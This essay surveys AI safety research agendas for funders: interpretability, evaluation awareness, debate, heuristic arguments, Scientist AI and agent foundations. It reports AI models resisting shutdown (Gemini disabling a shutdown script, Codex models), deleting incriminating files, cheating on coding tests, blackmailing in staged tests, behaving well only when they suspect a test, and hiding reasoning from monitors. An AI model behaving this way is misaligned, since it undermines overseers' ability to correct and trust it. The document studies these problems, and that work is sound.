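| Method | Lead time | Claim it could support | Main threat to validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment audits | 7 months, to Anthropic's pilot report | The model has no dangerous aim of a kind auditors could find | A model that can recognise or deceive its auditors |
| Anti-scheming training | Not credited separately in OpenAI's overview for Astra, 12 months on | Covert action is rare across a wide range of situations | Good behaviour that depends on suspecting a test |
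| Legible reasoning | 9 months, to Anthropic's update for Mythos Preview | Dangerous plans would appear in writing, where a monitor could catch them | Training, architectures or abilities that keep plans out of the text |
| Risk reports | 4 months, from the pilot to the report on Opus 4.6 | Several kinds of evidence together make the overall risk low | Dependence of the other evidence on the model's inability to deceive |

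## Interpretability: a field divided over near-term payoff

A model that could deceive its auditors would pass their behavioural tests, so some researchers study the computation inside the model instead. In December 2025 they disagreed publicly about how to do this. A leading team at Google DeepMind gave up the goal of understanding models completely and turned to problems where it could measure progress on current systems, much as the rule of thumb recommends. Within days, a researcher at OpenAI published a defence of the original goal.

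### What the field set out to do

Training adjusts a language model's weights until the model performs well, and nobody knows in advance what procedure will result. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover that procedure from the weights and the activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes a particular text. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei gives an example from Anthropic, the company he runs. When researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its internal representation of Dallas activated one for Texas, which combined with "capital" to activate Austin. Researchers call a chain of connected parts like this a circuit.

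Circuits are hard to find because most neurons respond to many unrelated concepts. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. One popular remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list. Ideally, each feature has a single meaning that a person can recognise. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case Anthropic had found at most about 3% of Sonnet's.

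### Why Google DeepMind's team changed direction

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda announced that his team at DeepMind no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. He had been losing faith in that goal for some time. In his introduction to an interview he recorded with Nanda in July 2025, Robert Wiblin reported that Nanda thought the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead.

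The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which it judged by how accurately they could reconstruct a model's activations from a given number of features. The scores improved, but the team didn't know what a smaller error would let it do that a larger one wouldn't. A perfect reconstruction would have been extremely useful, but it was unrealistic.

The team learned more when it tested the autoencoders on practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary classifier, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders also worked poorly for removing selected knowledge from models. They were better for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signals for whether a model has learned any facts about the person or place in a question. The team concluded that autoencoders are good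 for open-ended discovery, but that a researcher who already knows what to study should build a dataset for it. It made autoencoders a lower priority but didn't consider them useless.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also lists wider obstacles to full understanding. The reconstruction error shows no sign of disappearing. When a researcher disables one part of a network, other parts often compensate, which makes the experiment hard to interpret. Models now work through long chains of steps with outside tools, so researchers have far more to explain than a single prediction. Some researchers have made progress on models designed to be interpretable, but the team saw no sign that the techniques would become cheap enough for frontier models.

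The results on autoencoders are credible, partly because the team had worked on the technique itself and had reason to want it to succeed. They are strong evidence against devoting a large share of the field's effort to that technique, but weaker evidence against the possibility of full understanding. Another method might achieve it, and Nanda's team says it can't rule that out.

### Choosing a problem and measuring progress on it

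The team's new procedure starts with a problem that somebody must solve for AGI to go well. Researchers choose an intermediate goal, which the team calls a North Star, and then a proxy task that measures progress towards it on a current model. One such problem is that developers will need to know how aligned future models are. An intermediate goal is to stop models from acting differently when they recognise a test, and the proxy task is to suppress that behaviour in a current model.

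Researchers then start with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, or training a probe (a simple classifier) on the model's activations. They develop something more elaborate only when these fail. Researchers who don't yet have a proxy task can explore freely, but the team aims to check after about two weeks whether they are making progress. If they can't find an objective test of what they have learned, they should normally move on.

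One of the team's own investigations went unusually smoothly and didn't require looking at the model's activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems and had been told that it would shut down when it requested the next one. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its reasoning and found that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

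The same instruction doesn't work on every model. Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted. The simple method also relied on reasoning that people could read, and OpenAI has since found that Astra's reasoning reveals less to monitors than its predecessor's did. A team that always starts with the simplest method will get answers sooner, but it may come to depend on evidence that is becoming weaker.

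### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 experiment

The pragmatic camp's best example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic gave the model 100 invented scenarios in which it could gain something by behaving badly, for example by deleting evidence against itself. The model misbehaved in none of them, but in more than 80 it wrote that the situation looked like a test.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes how researchers tried to remove this awareness by steering, which means adding or subtracting a fixed pattern of activity (a vector) while the model runs. Ten of their 14 vectors were features from sparse autoencoders, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content", and the other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts. For example, they recorded the model's activations on "The following is a fictional scenario" and on the same sentence with "real" in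 place of "fictional", then subtracted one set from the other. They steered the model away from each vector at every token and ran the scenarios again.

Every vector made the model mention testing less often. Some also made it misbehave, with the highest rates at 8–9% of scenarios and most vectors at 0–5%. The researchers repeated the procedure with ten random features of the same strength. These reduced mentions of testing by less and caused no misbehaviour, so disturbing the model's internals does not by itself explain the result.

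The effect varied a lot between tests:

| Test | Mentions of testing, unsteered | Misbehaviour, unsteered | Misbehaviour, steered | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

The original score of zero was less informative than it looked, because fewer than 20 of the 100 scenarios showed how the model behaved when it didn't say it was being tested. By the earlier 3/*p* rule, 20 clean runs are compatible with a true rate of about 15%. The formula that corrects for test recognition can't help, because it turns a measured rate of zero into zero however many tests the model recognises. Steering gave Anthropic an estimate where it previously had almost no information.

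A safety assessment could use the experiment to reject the claim that Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaves in such situations. It could also report that the steered model did no worse than Claude Sonnet 4 on these tests, which suggests that much of the improvement was real. It couldn't treat 9% as an upper limit for ordinary use, because the researchers adjusted the strength of steering by trial and error and the model may still have partly recognized that it was being tested. The vectors could have represented something related to ethics as well as testing, which Anthropic thinks is unlikely but can't rule out. In one transcript the steered model deleted incriminating files without any visible reasoning, so steering may simply have made it reason less well.

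Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. Nanda's team goes too far in saying that Anthropic's ability to evaluate the model broke and that interpretability researchers fixed it. Steering helped Anthropic measure the problem in one model, but test recognition kept growing. In its assessment of the later Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models and that its internal representations largely distinguished evaluations from real use, though the effects on behaviour were still modest.

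The team also cites the experiment as evidence against sparse autoencoders, because a vector made from one pair of prompts did at least as well as autoencoder features that took years of research to develop. But the results were more even in longer conversations designed to provoke misconduct, where only two vectors raised several kinds of bad behaviour, one an autoencoder feature and the other made from a pair of prompts.

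### The case for understanding the whole network

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) argued that the ambitious programme was still viable, despite reports that it had failed. He works on interpretability at OpenAI but was speaking for himself.

He first argues that understanding a model's mechanism can distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour. He compares this to fixing software. A programmer can print a few values and guess at the problem, or can use a debugger to watch the program run and see at once that several assumptions were wrong. Similarly, a model that behaves well because it has good aims might give the same answers in every test as one that is waiting for an opportunity to misbehave.

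Gao also expects AGI to look very different from current models, and thinks people who know why an alignment method works are more likely to see when it will stop working. A developer who found a useful steering vector by trial and error doesn't get that warning. In the earlier formula's terms, Gao is claiming a higher *h*, the chance that results still hold for later systems.

#### Evidence from sparse circuits

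Gao's main evidence is a method he helped develop. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the models' weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which left the model less room to spread a concept across many neurons.

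The researchers then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping performance at a set level, replacing each removed part's activity with its average over the training data. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. When the researchers instead disabled only the circuit, performance collapsed, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

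They could explain the quotation-mark circuit completely. One neuron detects a quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head, a component that copies information between positions in the text, then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The whole circuit has nine connections. In 2022, researchers used a much larger circuit to explain a behaviour that Gao considers roughly as complex. It had over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in total.

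A second circuit led to a prediction that researchers probably would not have reached from behaviour alone. The model determined how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If that explanation was right, a longer list should dilute the average and cause the model to treat a nested list as a flat one. Longer lists did cause this error, both in the original model and in ordinary models of similar ability. DeepMind's team includes this kind of handcrafted adversarial example among its suggested proxy tasks, so the two camps agree about what counts as evidence of understanding but disagree about whether it is worth collecting from such small models.

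Gao and colleagues say that sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and are unlikely ever to match frontier models. They also struggled to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they interpreted only three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple. They had preliminary results from linking a sparse model to an ordinary one, so that researchers could study the first to explain the second.

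Newer work has moved from selected circuits to individual weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) reports that researchers could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. Gao had admitted that connections picked at random were much harder to understand than those in the circuits he displayed, and this result is progress on that weakness. However, the work still uses small models, and applying the method to ordinary networks would first require finding a suitable way to break up their weights.

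#### Whether full understanding is possible

A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* doubted that the goal made sense, because AI systems contain more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. Answering even one question about a model with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere changes the answer. If researchers settle for good but imperfect explanations, the commenter saw little reason to call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic. The commenter still wanted most of these projects to continue, because they seemed more likely to apply to very different future systems.

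Gao's case doesn't depend on complete understanding, though he sometimes writes as if it does. A partial explanation that reliably distinguished a scheming model from an honest one would be extremely valuable even if millions of other circuits remained unexplained. He also says the field can measure its progress, since every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests of understanding. A test that every technique fails doesn't help researchers much in choosing which one to improve, and Gao accepts that they must use weaker tests for now.

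### Breakthroughs without a plan, and proxies that drift

In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Richard, who works on a theory of intelligent agents, objected to choosing research by its expected impact within ten years. He argued that curiosity drives many of the most important discoveries and that it is almost impossible to predict how they will be useful. For example, Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories of mechanics and evolution would benefit the world, especially before they had developed them.

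Nanda's team had anticipated this objection. The team accepts that undirected science may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to keep doing it. It also acknowledges that its own members disagree. But it thinks curiosity-driven work already attracts more people than its value justifies, because researchers enjoy it. In the discussion, Rohin Shah, whom the team credits with influencing its views, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work.

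The examples of Newton and Darwin show that a demand for a plan would have excluded some great discoveries. They don't show how often open-ended research succeeds, because people who followed their curiosity for twenty years and found nothing are forgotten. Darwin also published his theory about two decades after he thought of it. Richard's argument is a good reason to keep some researchers free of deadlines, but it is little help to a developer who needs evidence in three years.

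Proxy tasks carry a different danger, which is that researchers can get better at the task without getting closer to the goal. Nanda's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write something like "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark of such cases but miss a model that deceives strategically. The team also criticizes the audit in which researchers looked for a planted aim. The auditors had a dataset containing the suspicious training documents, so some of their solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search.

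*The pragmatic interpretability trap* takes the complaint further. Interpretability tools take more resources to use than methods that read only a model's outputs, yet the pragmatic approach judges both by the same results. Only work that beats the simpler method then survives, and it may not be the work that produces understanding. The paper applies this critique to tools that translate a model's activations into ordinary language. Researchers can't trace which part of the activations led to a given explanation, and the explanation may describe thoughts the model never had.

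DeepMind's answer is to keep looking for flaws in the proxy task. Researchers should ask what a method would miss, test it on different data, and change the task when it no longer tracks the goal. They can also choose tasks that require understanding, such as predicting how a small change to a prompt will alter a model's behaviour. This is sensible, but it relies heavily on researchers' judgement, which proxy tasks were meant to keep in check. Nobody yet has a natural example of a strategically deceptive model to check the proxy against.

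The Sonnet 4.5 experiment fits the procedure less well than the team's summary suggests. According to the same post, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic began by wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not particularly helpful during the work. If his team had searched for whichever vector produced the most misconduct, it could have produced the finding artificially. DeepMind's team replies that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, so most researchers shouldn't copy its relaxed approach.

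### Amodei's dates for an ambitious programme

Ambitious interpretability may take years rather than decades. In April 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet that within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035, the field would have an "MRI for AI", a scan that finds a wide range of faults in even very advanced models. But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, so on his own estimates the scan could easily come too late.

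Anthropic now looks unlikely to meet the 2027 goal. It uses interpretability in its assessments, but only as one kind of evidence among several, and the Sonnet 4.5 team said it didn't yet understand the mechanism behind its result. A scan might not have predicted the Opus 4.6 attack that Anthropic discovered months late, but a company that could reliably detect most problems should have fewer such surprises. The goal is also hard to check, because nobody knows how many problems a model has. Planting faults and counting how many the auditors find would provide a rough check, if the planted faults resembled natural ones.

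Simple tools for monitoring a model's internals have spread faster. OpenAI's classifiers for Astra's internal activity, for example, resemble the probes DeepMind recommends. They can alert an investigator to a possible problem without explaining how the model works.

Ambitious interpretability could miss the 2027 goal and still succeed later. If Amodei is right about 2030–2035, we might give it a 0.5 chance, in the invented example from earlier, of being ready for a deadline in 2029–2036 and a 0.9 chance for a later one. With the other figures unchanged, it would beat the near-term agenda under equal leverage even if its benefit were 20% smaller. Under Levin's weights, it would still need a benefit about 2.3 times as large. If its supporters' dates are right, ambitious interpretability is a much better candidate for funding than a typical foundational agenda, but those supporters have already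 been too optimistic once.

### What one team's choice can tell other funders

DeepMind's experience supports the rule of thumb as advice about where to assign the next researcher. Simple methods answered some safety questions within a project or two, but after a year of work on autoencoder scores, the team was unsure what it had achieved. The team still wants some researchers to pursue ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several, and says it would welcome a complicated method that did well on an important task.

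Short deadlines are only part of the team's reasoning. It particularly values work that pays off within two to five years, but says it would want frequent tests against reality even if AGI were 20 years away. A funder who accepts this should consider how soon researchers can find out that they are wrong, as well as how soon their project can deliver. Gao's bracket-counting circuit gave him a prediction he could check immediately, although the programme it belongs to may need another decade.

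The near-term results also drew on older research that aimed to understand whole networks. Ten of the 14 vectors in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment came from sparse autoencoders, which researchers developed with that aim. Anthropic could probably have obtained its main result without the autoencoders, but they helped it find features that had grown more active during training. If every team had looked only for quick applications five years earlier, researchers would have had fewer tools to apply.

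Nobody ran the comparison that would settle the matter, in which similar teams follow each approach for several years and outsiders judge the results. DeepMind's team assessed its own change of direction, and it had frontier models, private training data and plenty of computing power. Interpretability also suits the rule unusually well, because even its most ambitious researchers can experiment on existing networks. Some foundational agendas study agents that nobody can build yet, and a two-week check of that work might show only that it is hard.

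## Foundational research and the cost of neglecting it

A funder who applied the rule of thumb strictly would pay for none of that work. The case for paying anyway is that methods fitted to current models may fail on later ones, that money spent later can't speed up some of the research needed to replace them, and that a field that waits for clear signs of failure will start too late.

### Whether success with current models will last

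Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment stress-testing team at Anthropic, considers most current language models pretty well aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from an internal Anthropic document, he explains why he is still very worried about future ones. People can read a record of what a current model did and decide whether it was acceptable. If it wasn't, they can change the training and check again. This stops working once models do things too complex for their overseers to judge, which he thinks hasn't happened yet.

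He also worries about models that behave well for the wrong reasons. Early in 2024 he had put rough probabilities on three ways this could end in catastrophe, and nearly two years later he went back over them:

| How a model could acquire bad aims | Estimate in early 2024 | What had happened by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training alone produces a misaligned model | 5–10% | Little sign of it, so he lowered the estimate to 1–5% |
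| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned character that the model can imitate | 10–15% | It happened, but the characters were easy to detect |
| Reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks produces an agent with long-term goals | 20–25% | Developers had barely begun such training |

The misaligned characters revealed themselves by writing down their plans or behaving like villains in films about AI. Hubinger expects more capable models to imitate subtler characters. He worries most about training AIs on tasks such as running a company for profit over several years, which reward them for gathering money and influence. Enough of this training might produce an agent that hides its aims to preserve them.

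The good results so far are only weak evidence that alignment is easy if they would be almost as likely were it hard. Suppose a funder starts out thinking alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and thinks that models would look as good as they do now with probability 0.95 if it is easy and 0.8 if it is hard. The funder should then raise the probability that alignment is easy only from 50% to 54%.

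Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gives a reason to move further. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he recalls that early models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning lied, cheated on coding tests and resorted to blackmail in staged situations. This made him nervous enough to write an internal memo in 2025, which he says aged badly. In Anthropic's automated audits, the models it released that September and November were much better aligned than those from May, and fairly simple changes to the training data accounted for much of the improvement. If the probability of this improvement was 0.45 in the hard case and 0.9 in the easy case, the same funder should move to 67%.

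Leike still calls alignment unsolved for models whose actions people can't understand. His team spent much of 2025 on ways to supervise hard tasks with no clear right answer, made little progress, and doesn't really know why. His trend also needs updating, since Anthropic has raised its rating of misalignment risk after its models attacked real systems. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, March 2026) concludes that models become better aligned as they improve, but too slowly for the rising stakes, which fits both developments.

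#### The reply from gradual progress

Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. In a reply to Hubinger, he argued that no single new model will be able to seize control of the world, so developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, as engineers do when a bridge falls. He also argued that each aligned model can help people supervise the next, slightly stronger one, citing an experiment in which non-experts working with an AI managed to supervise a stronger, misaligned model.

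Hubinger agrees that this is the main hope. But a misaligned model that helps to design its successor could pass on its own aims without taking over itself. If each generation has a 98% chance of passing on good aims, and nobody can detect a failure, the chance that good aims survive is about 82% after ten generations and 55% after thirty. People can correct failures while they can still check the results, so these figures apply only once checking fails. Hubinger says from experience that Anthropic still relies extensively on human review to find alignment problems.

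He adds that capability grows exponentially, so the gap between each model and its predecessor should keep widening. Whether it does depends on the unit of measurement. If the length of task a model can finish doubles with every generation, the gap in hours keeps growing but the ratio stays at two. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which works somewhat like a chess rating, recent progress has been close to linear. The reply from gradual progress works only if supervising a slightly better model stays about equally hard at every level, and nobody has measured whether it does above human level.

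A change in how developers build AI could break the chain more abruptly. In 2022 Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described an extreme version in which a system's capabilities suddenly generalise far beyond its training but its good behaviour does not. Progress since then has looked much more gradual, which counts against this scenario. A smaller break is more plausible, because one new architecture has already raised doubts about monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

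Different methods may also fail together. The Cognitive Revolution's March 2026 interview *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving* summarises the view of Irving, then at the UK AI Security Institute, that present techniques probably won't give very high reliability. He also sees some reason to expect them all to fail at once from the same basic causes. If he is right, spreading money across several near-term methods is a poor hedge, and funders need methods that rely on different assumptions.

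### Research that people can't do side by side

Soares argued separately in 2022 that anything that brings advanced AI forward leaves less time for alignment work that has to happen in sequence (which Ord called serial depth), even if it also attracts more people. For example, a new tool that saves a research team one year but brings the deadline forward by two leaves the team a year worse off.

A simple model shows how much this matters. If an agenda has *s* years of steps that must follow one another and *p* researcher-years of work that people can divide, then *n* researchers finish it in

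$$T = s + \frac{p}{n}$$

An agenda with six years of sequential work (*s* = 6) and 60 researcher-years of divisible work (*p* = 60) would take ten researchers 12 years, as would one with *s* = 2 and *p* = 100. With a hundred researchers, the first would still take 6.6 years, while the second would take three. A funder could safely leave the second agenda until about three years before a deadline, as long as a hundred suitable people were available. The first would be worthless if started that late, because it could not be finished in time.

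The model's assumptions about large teams are optimistic. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that two teams may do the same work, in which case the second result adds nothing. So extra researchers help only to the extent that someone can divide the problem into distinct, useful tasks and combine the results.

Researchers disagree about how large *s* is for alignment theory. UK AISI published a list of open problems in May 2025 and judged most of them "parallelizable and modular", meaning that researchers can solve one without waiting for the others. It thought existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many alignment theorists. If that is right, Soares's argument applies to much less of the field than he supposed.

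But the history of those problems supports him. Most come from AI debate, a training method that Irving and two co-authors proposed in 2018. By 2020, experiments with people had shown that a dishonest debater could win with arguments too tangled for anyone to refute. A repair proposed in 2025 depends on a new assumption that theorists are now studying. Nobody could have worked on that assumption in 2018, because nobody knew it would matter. Getting from the original proposal to the new assumption took seven years, but few people worked on it, so seven years is closer to an upper limit on *s* than an estimate.

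Much of the sequential work therefore seems to come early, before anyone can list problems for others to work on. This early work is slow, but if a hundred researchers can't do it faster than five, a funder can support it by paying for five and keep most of the budget for other things.

### If everyone waits for inability arguments to lapse

A funder might decide to begin foundational work only when inability arguments lapse, meaning developers can no longer argue that their models lack a dangerous capability. For cyberattack, this happened in August 2026. Methods for current models can fill part of the gap until foundational work is finished, but only while models are unable to fool those methods. If every funder waited until that inability argument lapsed too, an agenda that needs six years of sequential work would deliver results six years after developers first needed them.

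Developers could in principle stop and wait. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, said in June that we "definitely need better alignment techniques" to be confident about AI systems that build their own successors. But few companies would choose to pause for six years, and the pauses so far have lasted weeks.

The argument concerns what would happen if everyone put off foundational research, but some researchers are already doing it. Where a few good researchers already work on a long chain of research, an extra grant may add little. The argument also assumes that AI systems won't do the missing research themselves, though even if they do, unfinished theory may help them choose what to work on. So the case for a minimum level of foundational research is strong, but it doesn't favor any particular agenda.

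### Debate as the basis of a safety case

An overseer who can't check an answer may still be able to judge an argument about it. In AI debate, two systems argue over a question, a human judge picks the winner, and the developer rewards that system in training. Proponents hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie, which would make honesty the best way to win.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) works out what a developer would have to prove before relying on debate. Its example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, spending perhaps 12 hours on a problem that would take people one or two weeks. It sends back a paper, and the developer then wipes the data centre.

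The developer would claim that the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction ε of cases, and that so few errors can't cause unacceptable harm. This requires four things to be true:

- training has taught the systems to play the debate game about as well as possible;
- systems that play it that well are almost always right;
- they stay that way in use, because the developer keeps training them on debates about their work;
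- the setting tolerates a few errors.

The last point is partly arithmetic. Suppose a run contains 10,000 actions and successful sabotage takes 50 bad ones. An error rate of 0.1% allows about 10 bad actions, too few for sabotage to succeed. A rate of 1% allows about 100, so the argument fails. Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent chooses its errors to do as much harm as it can, so the argument can't rely on most errors normally being trivial. Longer runs make the argument harder to support because the number of errors grows with the number of actions.

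#### The theoretical gaps

In the original game, a dishonest debater could break an easy question into many hard subclaims containing a flaw that neither side could find, so the honest opponent knew the argument was wrong but couldn't say where. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), one player, the prover, still breaks up the question, but the other, the estimator, only assigns a probability to each subclaim. The prover then has to say which probability is wrong and in which direction, so it gains little from a flaw it can't locate.

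The method works only for questions whose answer doesn't flip when the probabilities change slightly, a condition called stability. If a question is unstable, the method returns no answer, which is safe but useless. Nobody knows how many real research questions are stable, and the safety case diagram leaves the space for evidence on this point blank.

Exploration is a larger gap. A model might avoid trying some winning arguments during training, so that the developer never rewards them and they never become habits. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out, but they are hopeful because the problem is better defined than detecting a scheming model. The developer only has to show that the model isn't giving up a large reward. Their approach also needs human judges without systematic biases, and evidence that ordinary training can find the best way to play.

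They say the argument isn't strong with current techniques, and they don't say when it might be. But the agent they have in mind is only slightly better than people, and its tasks would take a person 5 to 15 days, so developers could want this safety case within a few years. It would still fail for the most dangerous systems, because when a single action can be catastrophic, a low error rate isn't enough and the developer can't rely on correcting the model afterwards.

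Progress since then has been mixed. The new protocol appeared with its proofs a month after the sketch. Earlier experiments had found that debate helps judges when the debaters have information the judges lack, but had not found the same benefit when debaters don't have that advantage. Ryan Greenblatt told Transformer that simple methods of this general kind had worked better than he expected, though researchers had put in less effort than he had hoped. In September, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raised the new problem that a debater can follow the rules and answer honestly while still using the transcript to disclose information it shouldn't.

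Irving, who co-wrote the sketch, has since helped launch Resolution, a new organisation. Its opening post, "Alignment is not on track", warns that superintelligence may arrive in the next few years and that alignment may not be ready by then. He evidently doesn't regard short timelines as a reason to give up on theory.

### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded by Paul Christiano, wants explanations of neural networks that a computer can use even if no person can follow them. A proof would be ideal, but nobody expects to prove much about a network with billions of weights. In 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed a weaker alternative called a heuristic argument. It gives a best estimate based on the structure found so far, and the estimate changes when somebody points out more structure.

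Its starting point is to presume that two things are independent until there is a reason to think otherwise:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \approx P(A)\,P(B)$$

This could help with failures too rare to find by testing. As calculated earlier, a developer would need about 30 million clean tests to show that a model fails less than once in ten million. Suppose the failure requires two conditions inside the network, one occurring on one input in 1,000 and the other on one in 10,000. A developer could measure each rate with about a hundred thousand tests, and multiplying the two rates gives one in ten million.

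A single hidden trigger might switch on both, and the true rate could then be as high as one in 10,000, a thousand times the estimate. A good heuristic argument would have to reveal that link in the weights, since a safety case must address models that misbehave only when they receive a rare signal.

ARC's other proposed use is to explain why a model behaves well on trusted examples, then raise an alarm if a new answer looks fine but was produced for a different reason. This would support the claim that a model behaves well in use for the same reason it does in tests. Evaluation awareness undermines that claim, so even a rough version of this method would be valuable.

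ARC sets itself technical milestones rather than a delivery date. One is to settle the conjecture that, roughly, whenever a network has a wildly unlikely property, there is a short explanation for it. UK AISI lists this conjecture among the problems it would like other theorists to solve. In 2025 ARC adopted the more practical target of estimating a network's average output from its weights more accurately than random testing does with the same computing power. This target is much better for funders because they can see on small networks whether ARC is failing.

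There is still little evidence from real models. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC compared ways of estimating rare outputs in very small language models. Their methods beat random testing, but those that extrapolated from the network's internal activity did less well than those that searched for inputs likely to produce the rare output. An interpretability researcher has warned ARC against perfecting its mathematics before it knows which features of real networks the mathematics should describe. ARC's response is to work through toy networks and learn where its ideas fail, which is sensible but still far from applying those ideas to a frontier model.

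### Scientist AI

The design that Bengio and colleagues propose has two parts. One generates theories that might explain the data, and the other answers questions by weighing those theories. Neither takes actions to achieve a goal. To judge an action *a* proposed by some other AI, the system would work out the probability of harm *H* given the data *D*:

$$P(H \mid a, D) = \sum_{t} P(t \mid D)\,P(H \mid a, t)$$

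Here *t* is a theory, *P*(*t* | *D*) is how likely that theory is given the data, and the last term is how likely harm is if the theory is true.

Suppose the system assigns 99% probability to a theory on which the action does harm once in a million times, and 1% to a theory on which it does harm once in ten. The overall probability of harm is about one in a thousand. A monitor that used only the most probable theory would put the risk at one in a million and let the action through. This is why Bengio and colleagues insist that the system keep track of its own uncertainty.

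Used as a guardrail on an ordinary agent, Scientist AI would support a control argument, because a trustworthy system would block the agent's dangerous actions whatever the agent's goals were. It could also serve as the credible adviser in a deference argument. Both arguments depend on Scientist AI having no goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues propose several safeguards against hidden goals. One is to have the system answer as if it didn't exist, so that it has no reason to make a prediction come true by announcing it.

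They also expect the system to become safer with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution and more computation brings the system closer to it. This would reverse the pattern they see in current models. But the claim is about behavior in the limit, and a real system will stop short of that. Debate has the same weakness, since Buhl and Pfau's team has to assume that training gets close to the best possible play. In both cases, the theory describes the ideal result of training, but most of the risk arises before training reaches it.

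In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to build an early guardrail and, later, a full system. The developers' risk assessments described earlier rely on ordinary language models and simple classifiers as monitors, not on a guardrail of this kind. The early version may be close to what developers already have, so a funder should ask how much better it is at catching harmful actions than a well-prompted language model.

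### Agent foundations

Some researchers think alignment researchers don't yet know what they are trying to build. In *The Plan* (2021), John Wentworth wrote that people are fundamentally confused about agency and alignment. For instance, nobody can say how to tell whether one agent is trying to help another, or how to find every agent-like part of a trained network and identify its goals. He thought that until somebody could, improving models step by step against some measure of alignment was like improving a glider's range to reach the moon.

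He wants researchers to understand, for example, why training produces modules, so that they could work out what would happen in a new case. If they only trained many networks, measured how modular each one was, and fit a curve to the results, the curve would probably work until an engineer tried something unlike any of those networks. This is Gao's argument for ambitious interpretability, applied to every kind of agent instead of one network at a time.

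Wentworth started with abstraction, the question of which summaries of the world different minds would all find useful. With David Lorell, he has since developed a mathematical account of what they call natural latents. A variable Λ is a natural summary of several parts of a system, *X*₁ to *X*ₙ, if it meets two conditions at least approximately:

$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n \mid \Lambda) = \prod_i P(X_i \mid \Lambda) \qquad\text{and}\qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_{-i}) = 0 \ \text{ for every } i$$

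The left-hand condition requires that, once you know Λ, the parts give no further information about one another. The right-hand one uses entropy *H*, a measure of uncertainty, to require that you can still work out Λ if any one part is missing. The temperature of a gas nearly meets both conditions. Once you know it, examining one corner of the container gives you almost no further information about another, and you can measure the temperature without looking in any particular corner. When both conditions hold, two agents with different internal models but the same predictions can translate the summary from one model to the other. A tool built on this might show which human concepts a network uses and where.

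If the whole programme worked, it could support the claim that a network of any architecture contains no agent with dangerous aims, which is far more than an audit can show today. Wentworth put his chance of finishing in time above 50%, even though his median estimate for AGI was only 10 to 15 years away.

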